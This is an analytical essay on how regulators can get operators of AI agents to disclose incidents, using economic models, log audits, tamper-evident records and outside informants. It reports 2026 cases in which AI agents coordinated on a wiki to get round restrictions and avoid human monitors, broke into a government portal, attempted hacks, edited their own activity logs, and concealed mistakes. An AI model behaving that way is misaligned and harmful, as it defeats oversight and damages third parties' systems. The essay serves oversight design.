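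According to Wang and colleagues, a regulator that can pay firms should order the same amount of remediation throughout the cycle. If the law bars payments, the regulator should vary the amount over time to replace the missing payment, which presumably means requiring less of a firm that reports early. This would suit some AI incidents better than others. A regulator could let an early reporter do a narrower review of its old runs, but a security hole in a server has to be closed completely.

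A principal can also reward disclosure through how it treats the agent's operator later. The first chapter of *Essays On Dynamic Incentive Design* (2018), an economics dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, models a regulator that can't use money and instead uses its future regulation of firms to encourage them to monitor themselves and report violations. Customers can do something similar. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) reports that the jeans retailer Levi's ends its contract with a supplier it catches hiding a problem, but works on a solution with a supplier that admits one.

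### The exact solution

The 2024 paper extends the earlier model to firms that can hide an incident from inspectors. It also gives an exact solution for a case in which the possibility of hiding makes no difference and the problem reduces to the 2016 one. (Hiding has to be costly enough, and the clean-up must cost at least as much as the largest fine the firm can pay.) A firm that reports at time $t$ after the last inspection pays

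$$P_t = F e^{-\theta (L - t)}$$

where $F$ is the maximum fine, $L$ is the time between inspections, and $\theta$ is the rate at which the firm discounts future costs. The regulator covers the rest of the clean-up. In this version, the firm's only gain from waiting is that a payment next month hurts less than the same payment today. The charge therefore has to grow at the rate $\theta$, so that the growth cancels the gain.

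In one of the paper's numerical examples, the maximum fine is 10, clean-up costs 12, an inspection costs 2, an incident occurs every five periods on average, and $\theta = 1$. Solving the paper's equation for the cycle length gives an inspection about every 1.7 periods. A firm that reports right after an inspection pays about 1.8 of the 12 for clean-up, while one that reports just before the next inspection pays 10.

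A discount rate of 100% per period makes the reward look larger than it would usually be. At 10% a year, with a \$15 million fine and inspections every 60 days, a 1.6% reduction in the fine would offset the interest an operator earns by waiting. The previous section required an 80% reduction because the regulator had only a one-in-five chance of discovering the incident. Here discovery is certain within 60 days, so the inspection provides most of the incentive and the reward only has to offset the gain from delay. Real operators gain other things from waiting besides interest.

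Halving the maximum fine to 5 lengthens the interval in the same example to about 2.5 periods. A higher fine therefore goes with more frequent inspections, as in the 2016 paper, whereas Becker argued that a high fine lets the regulator inspect less. This is because every firm in this model reports at once, so nobody pays the fine. Inspections let the regulator charge more for reports and so cover less of the clean-up itself, and they are more effective at this when the fine is large.

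The formula also leaves out the harm an incident does to other people, because the reward only has to match what the operator gains from silence. A regulator that offered its biggest rewards for the most harmful incidents would be using the wrong measure, unless operators also had more to gain by hiding them.

### Known dates or surprise visits

*Time to Come Clean?* (Kim, 2015) compares random with periodic inspections when a firm can choose whether and when to disclose a violation, and finds that random inspections aren't always better. When firms can't disclose anything, announcing the date of an inspection may well be a mistake.

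The figures from the simplified schedule show how this can happen, though the example is not Kim's. Suppose reporting earns a fixed discount of \$500,000. If inspectors come every 60 days on known dates, the operator reports the day before the visit, so the regulator learns of an incident after about 30 days on average. If inspectors instead come at random, with a one-in-60 chance each day, another day of silence gains the operator \$20,000 and carries a one-in-60 chance of losing the discount, an expected loss of about \$8,300. The operator therefore never reports, and the regulator learns of the incident only through an inspection, after 60 days on average.

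A fixed discount of more than \$1.2 million would make the operator report at once even under random inspections. But the regulator would then give up that much on every incident, whereas the falling reward averages only \$600,000 if incidents are equally likely on any day. A known inspection date halves the average discount because a small reward is enough to make the operator report when it knows the inspectors are coming the next day.

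Kim also finds that firms' choice of when to disclose can lead to only partial disclosure. In that case, heavier penalties go together with more frequent inspections instead of replacing them.

Known dates work less well if operators can hide things before the visit. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised and evaded emissions tests. In the 2024 model by Wang and colleagues, a firm can spend an amount $h$ to deceive the inspectors, so it will never pay more than $h$ to report. If the deception always works, the best policy has two phases. The charge for reporting first rises to $h$ with no inspections at all. It then stays at $h$, and the inspectors come at random at the rate

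$$q = \frac{\theta h}{F - h}$$

The numerator is the firm's gain per unit of time from delaying a payment of $h$. The denominator is its loss if an inspection catches it before it has either hidden or reported the incident. At this inspection rate, the expected loss from waiting equals the gain. With $F = 10$, $h = 5$ and the other figures as before, the first phase lasts about 1.25 periods, and the random visit follows after one more period on average.

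For operators of AI agents, $h$ may be very small. If an operator can delete a log at no expense and without leaving a trace, the regulator can't charge it anything for reporting, however large the fine. Rewards of this kind therefore need records that the operator can't alter without detection.

### Learning when something happened

Unlike most models of hidden information, *Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021) studies an agent who can hide when something happened. A new technology becomes available at a random time, and only the agent can see and prove that it has. Using the technology in the principal's interest would leave the agent worse off, so the agent is tempted to conceal it. In one of the paper's examples, a manager notices that a subordinate is ready for promotion but would rather keep her.

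Let $x_u$ be what the agent enjoys at time $u$ while it stays silent, $X_t$ the total value to it of disclosing at $t$, and $\rho$ its discount rate. It discloses promptly if, for every later date $s$,

$$X_t \ge \int_t^s e^{-\rho(u-t)} x_u\,du + e^{-\rho(s-t)} X_s$$

The right-hand side is the benefit of staying silent until $s$ plus the value of disclosing then. Curello and Sinander prove that in the best schemes the two sides are always equal, so the agent is indifferent between disclosing now and disclosing later. The falling reward in the table has the same property, with $x$ at \$20,000 a day and no discounting.

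The inequality also suggests that a principal can make silence worse for the agent instead of making disclosure more rewarding. In an important special case, the best scheme treats a silent agent generously until a deadline and poorly afterwards. In Germany and France, for example, a worker who hides a job offer loses most of their unemployment benefit once the deadline passes. In the general case, the decline may be gradual, as it is in Italy.

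Deadlines of this kind don't work well for incidents. A worker who really hasn't had an offer loses the benefit too, and by the same logic a regulator would tighten the rules for an operator simply because it had nothing to report. That might be reasonable for discoveries that an operator ought to make eventually, such as a cheaper way of keeping its AI agents out of other people's systems. (Curello and Sinander have a similar example, in which firms find costly ways to cut emissions.) For incidents, it would be better to reduce the value of silence for operators that have had one. If most of the \$20,000 a day comes from avoiding headlines, a regulator could keep early notices confidential for a few weeks. Each dollar this takes off the daily value of silence lowers the starting reward by \$60.

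Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, is more sceptical about tying money to reports. A drug company hires a scientist who may privately obtain a promising result before the drug succeeds. Once he has that result, a smaller bonus is enough to keep him working. The company would therefore like to cut his bonus when he reports it, so he hides it. Li shows that the company can do no better than to announce in advance a schedule of success bonuses that depends only on time. Reports can still inform other decisions. For example, the US National Institutes of Health use progress reports to decide whether to continue a grant, but generally fix the yearly amounts at the start.

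In an extension, Li lets the scientist hide a success. Bonuses that rise over time would then tempt him to delay reporting it, and under certain conditions the best bonuses never rise. This is close to the reasoning for rewarding disclosure less the later it comes.

### Invented reports

Li's scientist could also fake a promising result, but he has no reason to, because it would only get him the lower bonus. That protection disappears if operators are paid for reporting. An operator with no incident could then collect \$1.2 million by inventing one the day after an inspection.

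Let $v$ be the chance that a check exposes an invented report, $R$ the reward, and $G$ the penalty for inventing it. Inventing doesn't pay if

$$G \ge \frac{1-v}{v}R$$

At $R$ = \$1.2 million, a penalty of \$300,000 is enough if $v$ = 80%, but it has to be \$4.8 million if $v$ = 20%. Services Australia confirmed the hole in its server in about two working days, so inventing a break-in of that kind would be risky. Inventing an incident that left traces only in the operator's own logs would be much safer. Curello and Sinander make a related point about agents that can't prove what they report. Nothing changes as long as the principal sees its own results in real time, because it can then easily test the claim.

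A regulator should at least check a report before rewarding it. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) describes a principal with no money to offer who inspects some of the agents and rewards those whose reports prove true. But this depends on the principal being able to commit to the whole arrangement in advance, and verification doesn't help against real incidents that an operator has staged. For example, an operator could let an AI agent stray into a harmless part of someone's website and then report it.

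Discounts avoid nearly all of this. When a report costs at least \$300,000, an operator with nothing to report won't invent an incident. An operator with a serious incident may still report it as a minor one, as in the last section, so reports still need checking.

### Aviation's non-punitive reports

American aviation gives up most punishment in exchange for reports. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which showed that the parties involved were not sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and receives the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, maintenance technicians and ground staff can all file reports. NASA employs active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics,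 to work on them. According to an earlier FAA circular, NASA returns the strip that identifies the reporter and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident (FAA, 2021). NASA forwards those reports to the responsible agencies with the names attached. Second, if the FAA hears of a violation from someone else, a pilot who filed a report can avoid the sanction, though the finding of a violation stays on record (the law firm Shackelford, *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*). The pilot qualifies only if the violation was inadvertent, he reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has not found him guilty of another in the past five years.

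NASA counts the 10 days from the event. AOPA says they run from the event or from the date when the pilot knew, or should have known, of the violation. For AI agents, this difference would determine whether the waiver was useful. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, so a limit of 10 days from the event would have expired before OpenAI had anything to report.

The reports help the FAA find weak points in the aviation system and give researchers material on human error. They can show that a kind of mistake happens and how it came about, but not how often it happens, since 100 reports could come from 200 events or from 1,000. The waiver probably also skews the sample. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, and they have most reason to do so when someone else may have seen the mistake.

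Removing the names would be a serious drawback for AI incidents that need urgent repair. Services Australia had to know which server had the flaw, so a report without that detail would not have helped. The clean-record condition also suits individual pilots better than companies. A firm with millions of AI agent runs could easily lose its eligibility in the first year and would then have little reason to report for the next five.

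The more useful lesson is probably how the FAA makes its promise of leniency believable, which is also the shipowner's problem. The FAA has written its restriction into federal regulations, and NASA holds the reports. According to the FAA's circular, NASA has never breached confidentiality. A government that promised an AI company leniency would need similar safeguards, because ministers are under great pressure to be tough after a break-in. OpenAI reported the Medicare incident itself and still faced a parliamentary inquiry within a month.

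### Paying for harm

Rewarding early disclosure may sound like paying companies for the damage they do. That objection only partly applies to the 2016 model, where the hazards are bad luck, such as equipment failures or natural events, as ESMT Berlin explains, and no reward could make them more common. But an operator decides how carefully to run its AI agents, and if rewards make incidents cost it less, it has less reason to prevent them.

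A regulator can correct for this by raising the whole schedule. Suppose an incident should cost an operator \$3 million on average, as in the last section. The falling discount averages \$600,000, so the regulator fines operators it catches \$3.6 million. Reporting then costs between \$2.4 million and \$3.6 million, depending on the date. On average, the operator spends as much on prevention as before, and it still reports at once.

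However, prevention would vary over the inspection cycle. An incident just after an inspection costs the operator a third less than one just before the next inspection, so a shrewd operator would schedule its riskiest runs for the first few days of the cycle. The correction also fails if a firm can't pay \$3.6 million, in which case the regulator has to accept either less prevention or later reports.

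Aviation deals with the objection by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. This is fair, and probably necessary for public support, but a pilot who broke a rule on purpose gets nothing for reporting it. An AI rule that excluded reckless operators would likewise give them no reason to come forward, so the regulator would have to find their incidents itself.

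## The case for records and inspections

Penalties and discounts change what an operator wants to tell the principal, but they don't let the principal see whether a report is true. Supporters of records and inspections therefore argue that a report is worth little unless later evidence can contradict it.

An operator can pass off any serious incident as a minor one if there is no evidence to check its report against. A log entry or a trace on a victim's server could expose the lie.

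### Which claims to check

The standard model comes from Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). An investor lends money to the owner of a business. Only the owner sees what the business earns, but the investor can pay to examine the books, which show the exact amount. Every claim that the investor leaves unexamined must lead to the same repayment, because otherwise the owner would always make the claim that led to the lowest one. An owner who wants to repay less has to open the books. The resulting contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either pays a fixed sum or goes through something like bankruptcy.

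If this scheme were applied to AI agents, an operator would pay a standard charge for any incident unless it opened its logs and showed that the incident was minor. But an operator would pay least by claiming that nothing happened, so by the same logic the regulator would have to examine every operator that reports nothing, which would be very expensive. Townsend also showed that checking at random can cost less than always checking. Kaplow and Shavell's regulator does this by examining only a share of the operators that report nothing.

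The model assumes that records exist. If an operator's logs are gone, inspectors can't establish what happened, however much the principal spends, so a duty to keep records has to come before any programme of inspections.

### Which records to keep

Logs cost money to store and read, so a regulator needs some way of deciding which ones matter. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) supplies a test, the informativeness principle. Let $a$ be the operator's hidden level of care, $x$ an outcome that the regulator already sees, and $y$ an extra signal. The signal has value if, for some outcome $x$ and two levels of care $a$ and $a'$,

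$$P(y \mid x, a) \ne P(y \mid x, a')$$

In other words, the signal must still depend on the operator's care once the regulator knows the outcome.

Suppose careful operators have an incident in 10% of months and careless ones in 20%. An incident then doubles the odds that the operator was careless. Suppose also that, in months with an incident, careful operators have a complete log 90% of the time and careless ones 60%. An incident with a complete log raises the odds of carelessness by only a third, while an incident with gaps in the log multiplies them by eight. A fine that depends on both the incident and the log can therefore fall mainly on careless operators. The number of newspaper articles about the incident probably provides no further evidence of carelessness, since it depends on what happened and on what else was in the news that week, so basing the fine on press coverage would only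 make it depend more on luck.

The extra signal is valuable in Holmström's model because the agent dislikes risk, and a better signal makes the penalty depend less on luck. If an operator didn't mind risk and could pay any fine, the principal would need no signal beyond the incident itself. The principle also leaves out the cost of collecting the signal.

### Getting an honest probability

An operator often doesn't know whether a run contained an incident and only has a suspicion. A regulator can ask for that suspicion as a number. The operator states a probability $q$, and an audit later reveals $y$, which is 1 if the run contained an incident and 0 if it didn't. The operator receives

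$$1-(q-y)^2$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the operator really believes. It expects to receive $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $1-q^2$ with probability $1-p$. Adding these up and rearranging gives

$$1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

The operator controls only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the payment otherwise, so the operator does best by reporting the truth. Economists call a payment with this property a proper scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this one in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

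As with early disclosure, a charge of $S(q-y)^2$ can replace the payment. With $S$ at \$1 million, an operator that believes the probability is 30% and reports it expects to pay \$210,000. If it reports zero instead, it expects to pay \$300,000.

This works less well when the operator gains from a low number and audits are rare. Suppose the regulator audits 1% of runs, and each percentage point the operator admits to costs it \$50 in goodwill. An operator that believes the true figure is 30% will state 5%, because the risk of an audit is too small to outweigh the loss of goodwill. To get an answer within one point of what the operator believes, the regulator would have to raise $S$ to \$25 million. The chance of an audit must also not depend on the answer. If low numbers attract more audits, operators will overstate to avoid them, unless the regulator divides the charge by the chance of an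 audit for that answer.

The charge also makes it expensive for an operator not to know whether an incident occurred. An operator that honestly states 10% still expects to pay \$90,000 when $S$ is \$1 million. If it searches its records and finds out whether there was an incident, it can state zero or 100% and pay nothing. The search described in the section on penalties costs \$100,000 and finds an incident one time in ten. It pays for itself once $S$ exceeds about \$1.1 million if an audit is certain, or \$5.6 million if the regulator audits one operator in five. For an incident that occurs in only 2% of cases, the second figure rises to \$25.5 million, so rare incidents are expensive to uncover this way too.

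A scoring rule penalizes only bad estimates. An operator that has an incident every day and reports each one with certainty would pay nothing under the rule, so the regulator still needs a separate fine for the incidents.

### When the data are too scarce to measure anything

A regulator may want to know what share of an operator's last million runs entered a system without permission. Auditing one run can't reveal that share, but it can give the operator a reason to report its estimate truthfully. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the example of a drug company that has tested a medicine and may have falsified the results. The agency can afford to test the medicine on only one random patient, and the result counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the company receives 1 minus the squared gap between its stated success rate and that result, it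 does best to state its true average estimate. The same holds for the million runs, because the chance the operator assigns to a random run containing an incident equals its average estimate of the share.

The regulator cannot tell from one audited run how sure an operator is. Suppose two operators both expect incidents in 2% of runs. One is certain of the figure. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that no runs had incidents and a 10% chance that a faulty model version caused them in a fifth of all runs. The regulator can tell the two apart by auditing two runs and also asking each operator for the probability that both contain an incident, which is 0.04% for the first operator and 0.4% for the second. In general, Azrieli and colleagues find that one trial (here, an audited run) is enough to elicit the average and two are enough for the variance as well, but no finite number is enough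 for the median or the most likely value.

Some data errors also do less harm here than they would in a measurement. If auditors are known to miss a third of incidents, the regulator can compare their findings with two-thirds of the stated share, and stating the true share is still the best choice. But the incentive to do so is weaker, so the charge has to be 2.25 times as large to compensate.

The practical obstacle is the size of the charge. An operator that believes the probability is 2% but reports zero adds only \$400 to its expected payment when $S$ is \$1 million. Azrieli and colleagues point out that the principal can scale up the incentive without limit, but a small firm may not be able to pay the resulting charge.

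*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies an expert who must spend effort to get information, while the principal sees only a noisy signal of the true state. A signal that reveals even a little about every possible state is enough to motivate any feasible amount of learning, but the principal may have to pay more when the signal is noisier.

Xia also shows that the best evidence for motivating an expert can differ from the best evidence for other purposes. In one of his examples, recast here as two ways of checking runs, check A flags 70% of the runs that contain an incident and 30% of the clean ones, while check B flags 50% and 20%. A flag from B is slightly stronger evidence of an incident, so neither check is better for every decision. But if the operator gets a bonus only when its report agrees with the check, check A always motivates it more cheaply,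 whatever looking costs the operator.

It may be hard to persuade a legislature to adopt a rule based on squared errors, and *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) offers a simpler one. An expert estimates a number, and the principal has a fixed budget that it can't use for anything else. For most common patterns of error, including the bell curve, the principal gets the most precise estimates by paying the whole budget if the estimate is within a set distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise. Under narrower assumptions, the result also holds when the principal sees only a noisy signal of the truth. A regulator could therefore offer a fixed discount to an operator whose count of affected websites is close to what forensic evidence later suggests.

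### What a random sample catches

The audits discussed so far test a particular answer. A regulator can also audit logs to find incidents that nobody has mentioned. If $n$ of an operator's runs contain an incident and the regulator reads a random share $f$ of all the runs, the chance of finding at least one incident is $1-(1-f)^n$.

| Runs with an incident | 1% sample | 1% sample, auditor misses one in three | 5% sample |
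|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 28.4% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 86.6% | Almost 100% |

The first column assumes that the auditor picks runs independently and at random, recognises every incident it reads, and works from complete logs that the operator can't alter after learning which runs the auditor will read. In practice, an auditor can read an incident and miss it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's first scan of its own evaluation transcripts missed one of four incidents. The result also depends on picking runs individually. If the auditor saves effort by pulling all the runs for 1% of tasks, and the 300 incidents belong to six tasks, its chance of finding at least one incident drops from 95% to 6%.

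Random sampling works well for finding swarms of agents but poorly for finding a break-in carried out in a single run. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had its own run, a 1% random sample of runs would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. The run that broke into the Medicare portal would have had only a 1% chance of being selected.

To catch a case like that, the regulator has to review the runs where trouble is likely. The Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests before the break-in, and a log should record such refusals. If an outside server refuses a request in 2% of all runs, reading all of those runs takes twice as much work as reading a 1% random sample, but it would certainly have included the Medicare run.

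The random sample is still useful because it gives a rate, which voluntary reports can't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cyber test 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, or 8%. (Developers had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the figure doesn't carry over to ordinary use.)

### When to inspect

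Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study how a principal should time inspections of a firm whose quality changes gradually with its effort. A principal that mainly wants to know the firm's current quality should inspect at fixed intervals, because what it learns from each inspection gradually becomes outdated. Random inspections, with the same chance every day, are better if the principal mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, because a firm that knows the next inspection is months away has less reason to make an effort now.

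Log audits blur this distinction because an inspector can read what happened weeks ago, if the operator still has the logs. Suppose inspectors come every 60 days and the operator deletes logs after 30. The operator can do its riskiest runs in the first half of the cycle, and no inspector will ever read the logs. If inspectors come at random, with a one-in-60 chance each day, every run has a 40% chance of a visit while its log still exists. If the operator keeps logs for at least 60 days, inspectors on the fixed schedule can check every run.

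Keeping records for only 30 days would also have been too short for the operator itself. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in by searching old records up to 54 days after it happened. Under a 30-day limit, those records might already have been deleted.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess three ways of learning what AI agents do once they are in use, including use inside the firm that built them. An agent identifier lets a website recognise that it is dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring analyses the agent's activity as it happens, and an activity log records it for later. The paper does not recommend introducing these measures immediately, because all three could harm privacy and concentrate power in the companies that collect the data.

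The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that identifiers were missing where they would have helped most. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection itself four days later. Hugging Face could have identified the model at once if the requests had carried an identifier and the AI agents hadn't removed it.

Companies use monitoring unevenly. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, no monitor was reading the AI agents' reasoning during the evaluation that led to the attack. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is a claim about its own product. In another case, a model in training was leaving itself instructions to conceal its mistakes, and a monitor that covered 20% of samples caught this only after six weeks. The sample was probably large enough,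 since a behaviour that occurs only 20 times has a 99% chance of appearing in it. The delay was more likely in recognising the behaviour or acting on the alert. Hugging Face also had trouble acting on alerts, because its security software connected the early signs of the attack but didn't rate them serious enough to call the engineer on duty.

### Who holds the logs

The operator usually has the only complete log. Even this log may leave out what users type. Chan and colleagues note that an operator may choose not to store it, out of respect for users' privacy.

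Outsiders who want to read the full log therefore need the operator's permission or a legal power. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and its partner Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. (They state that, except where they noted it, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.)

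Records can also be lost for mundane reasons, and a demand to preserve them after an incident only protects what is left. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's AI agents exchanged messages through an internal software repository. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt the service. Fifteen American states later demanded that evidence about the attack be kept, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

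An operator or an AI agent could also edit a log. When someone challenged one agent in UK AISI's tests, it changed the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. An AI agent shouldn't be able to write to its own log, so separate software has to keep the log.

Cryptography can expose later edits by the operator. A program computes a short fingerprint of each log entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing any entry changes every fingerprint that follows. The operator sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each day. When an inspector later reads the log, he recomputes the chain and checks it against the fingerprints the regulator received. A standard fingerprint is 32 bytes, even for OpenAI's 50 petabytes, and reveals nothing about users. The rewards in the last section required that incidents be hard to hide, and if operators had to send these fingerprints,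 it would be hard to hide an incident by editing old logs.

But a chain of fingerprints can't show that the operator logged everything. To check that, somebody has to compare the log with traces the operator doesn't control.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents turned it into a message board, where they swapped answers and tips on getting round restrictions and avoiding human monitors. Simon Willison, a software developer, summarises the timeline on his blog. The agents began posting links there on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made around 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry in early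 July.

Reuters reported on 4 September that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They had good circumstantial evidence that OpenAI was behind the edits. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site afterwards. OpenAI confirmed its role the next day.

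According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had already known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. It says it had treated the episode as misaligned behaviour, similar to cases it had already published, and not as a security incident. That distinction may be sincere, but it meant that the public learned of the episode from outsiders 103 days after the AI agents arrived on the wiki.

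Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that it took people searching the web to find the breakout. The wiki's moderator had in fact noticed the edits after nine days, but had no reliable way of knowing that they came from one company's AI agents.

The wiki can't show when OpenAI found out. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody there may have known in June, but the edits would also have stopped if a training run had ended. The researchers also had only what the AI agents wrote on the wiki. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that they said the agents' reasoning would probably reveal much more about their motives. OpenAI's internal records could settle when the company found out and what the agents' motives were.

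### Transluce's scans

A second outside record came from urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address in its own browser and publishes a report. AI agents used it to reach websites that they couldn't reach directly, which left public reports on a site that OpenAI doesn't control. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues, who work mainly at or with the independent research lab Transluce, released data on about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026).

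The scans include three attempts to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which was also the Medicare agent's first target. As in the Medicare case, the AI agents turned to hacking after ordinary requests failed, which supports auditing runs with refusals first. The researchers found no evidence that any attempt worked, though in the Australian case the agents got round a block by fetching an already public file from a test server.

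The wiki edits and the scans are separate records that partly describe the same AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that thousands of the scans targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki agents and stopped on the same day as the wiki edits. The researchers link two of the three hacking attempts to the wiki swarm, whose origin OpenAI had confirmed. The scans are therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker independent evidence of whose agents they were. The scans also go back further, with clear signs of AI agents from 6 March and fainter ones from November 2025.

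Compared with what OpenAI disclosed, the outside records did well on some incidents and badly on the most serious one for Australia:

| Episode in 2026 | Trace outside OpenAI | Who brought it to light | What the trace left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki message board, May to July | Edits and server logs | Two researchers | When OpenAI knew |
| Three hacking attempts, May and June | Public scan reports | Transluce | Whose AI agents, in one case |
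| Medicare break-in, June | Traces on the portal's server | OpenAI, by email | Nearly everything, since nobody noticed them |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's security logs | Hugging Face | Which model did it |

Outsiders found what was public or noisy, but the quiet break-in came to light because OpenAI searched its own records. Outsiders may also see less in future. On 14 June, AI agents tried to register an account with urlquery.net, where account holders can keep their scans private, so the researchers can't rule out successful attacks that they never saw. Researchers do keep finding new sources. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a Portuguese web archive to find failed attacks on an American and a Canadian government site, described in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. But one of the later entries in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*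 lists both the model and the operator as unknown.

A regulator could combine the two kinds of record by taking a list of incidents that outsiders had found and asking the operator for the matching log entries. A missing entry would expose a gap in the log. The share of those incidents that the operator had already reported estimates $ds$, the chance from the opening section that an operator both detects and discloses an incident. If outsiders find 20 incidents and the operator had reported 10 of them, $ds$ is about 50%, and an operator that has made 40 reports has probably had about 80 incidents. The true number is likely to be higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both sides to find. Until 10 September, the Medicare break-in would have been missing from both the outsiders' list and the operator's reports.

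## The case for several informants, and what happens with several principals

If a principal hears from developers, users, affected parties and employees as well as the operator, it stays ignorant of an incident only if all of them miss it or keep quiet. The operator also gains less from staying silent if it expects someone else to report the incident.

### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named two ways of watching an agent. The US Congress has a hard time seeing what government agencies do. It can send people to look, which they called a police patrol, or give private parties a way to complain when an agency departs from what Congress wants, which they called a fire alarm. They argued that alarms are more efficient, so a Congress that rarely patrols hasn't necessarily neglected its job. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms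 and Democratic Accountability*, add that an alarm requires almost nothing of the recipient, and that agencies may behave better just because they expect one.

The log audits in the last section are patrols, which require an auditor to search millions of runs. An alarm comes from an affected party, such as a website owner, who only has to watch one server. But an alarm works only if the affected party notices the harm, identifies whose AI agent caused it, and reaches someone who acts.

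The table uses invented figures to show what alarms could add to inspections that find 20% of incidents, if the two are independent. The last column is the most a regulator can charge for a voluntary report, using the condition $r \le ps$ and a \$15 million penalty for silence.

| Alarms from affected parties | Chance that an alarm works | Chance of discovery | Highest charge for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
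| None | 0% | 20% | \$3.0 million |
| They notice 30% of incidents, can name the operator in half of those, and reach someone 60% of the time | 9% | 27% | \$4.1 million |
| They can always name the operator | 18% | 34% | \$5.2 million |
| They can also always reach someone | 30% | 44% | \$6.6 million |

Naming the operator every time raises the ceiling by about \$1.1 million without extra inspections. An alarm that names nobody still lets the owner repair the server, but it gives the operator no reason to come forward.

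### When alarms fail

An affected party can miss a harm, as Services Australia missed the Medicare break-in. Other harms go unnoticed because each victim loses so little. If an AI agent overcharges a million customers by a dollar each, few will check.

Some parties even benefit from an incident. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast in which people complain when an official refuses them a benefit but not when the official wrongly grants one, much as students complain only about grades that are too low. A user whose AI agent got the right figures by breaking into a database has no reason to complain either.

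Victims who do notice may not know whom to blame, like the moderator who spent weeks deleting edits from the German wiki. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding, which links an AI agent's actions to a person or company as a number plate links a car to a driver. An intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. They concede that people can strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove watermarks. Websites could turn away AI agents without an identifier, but they would first have to recognise them as AI agents.

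Other informants complain too much. Cameron and Gordon recount a study of appeal judges who dissent to alert a higher court. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops paying attention. Website owners who dislike all automated traffic could lose a regulator's attention in the same way.

A biased alarm can still be useful, though. In Cameron and Gordon's own analysis, a politician's electoral challenger can be a very informative source, as long as voters can check the challenger's claims with almost no effort. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is probably a rival company. A regulator would learn little from the rival's accusations alone, but a lot if they came with server logs that it could match against the operator's.

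Alarms also depend on someone keeping watch and someone responding. Seifter (2018) finds that US state agencies are less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely. Smaller governments may be similarly exposed to AI agents, and New South Wales learned of its own case from OpenAI. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* analyses 13 million public comments on proposed federal rules and finds that members of Congress respond selectively. Politicians may therefore ignore an alarm raised by a victim they have no reason to please.

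### Who knew what about the attack on Hugging Face

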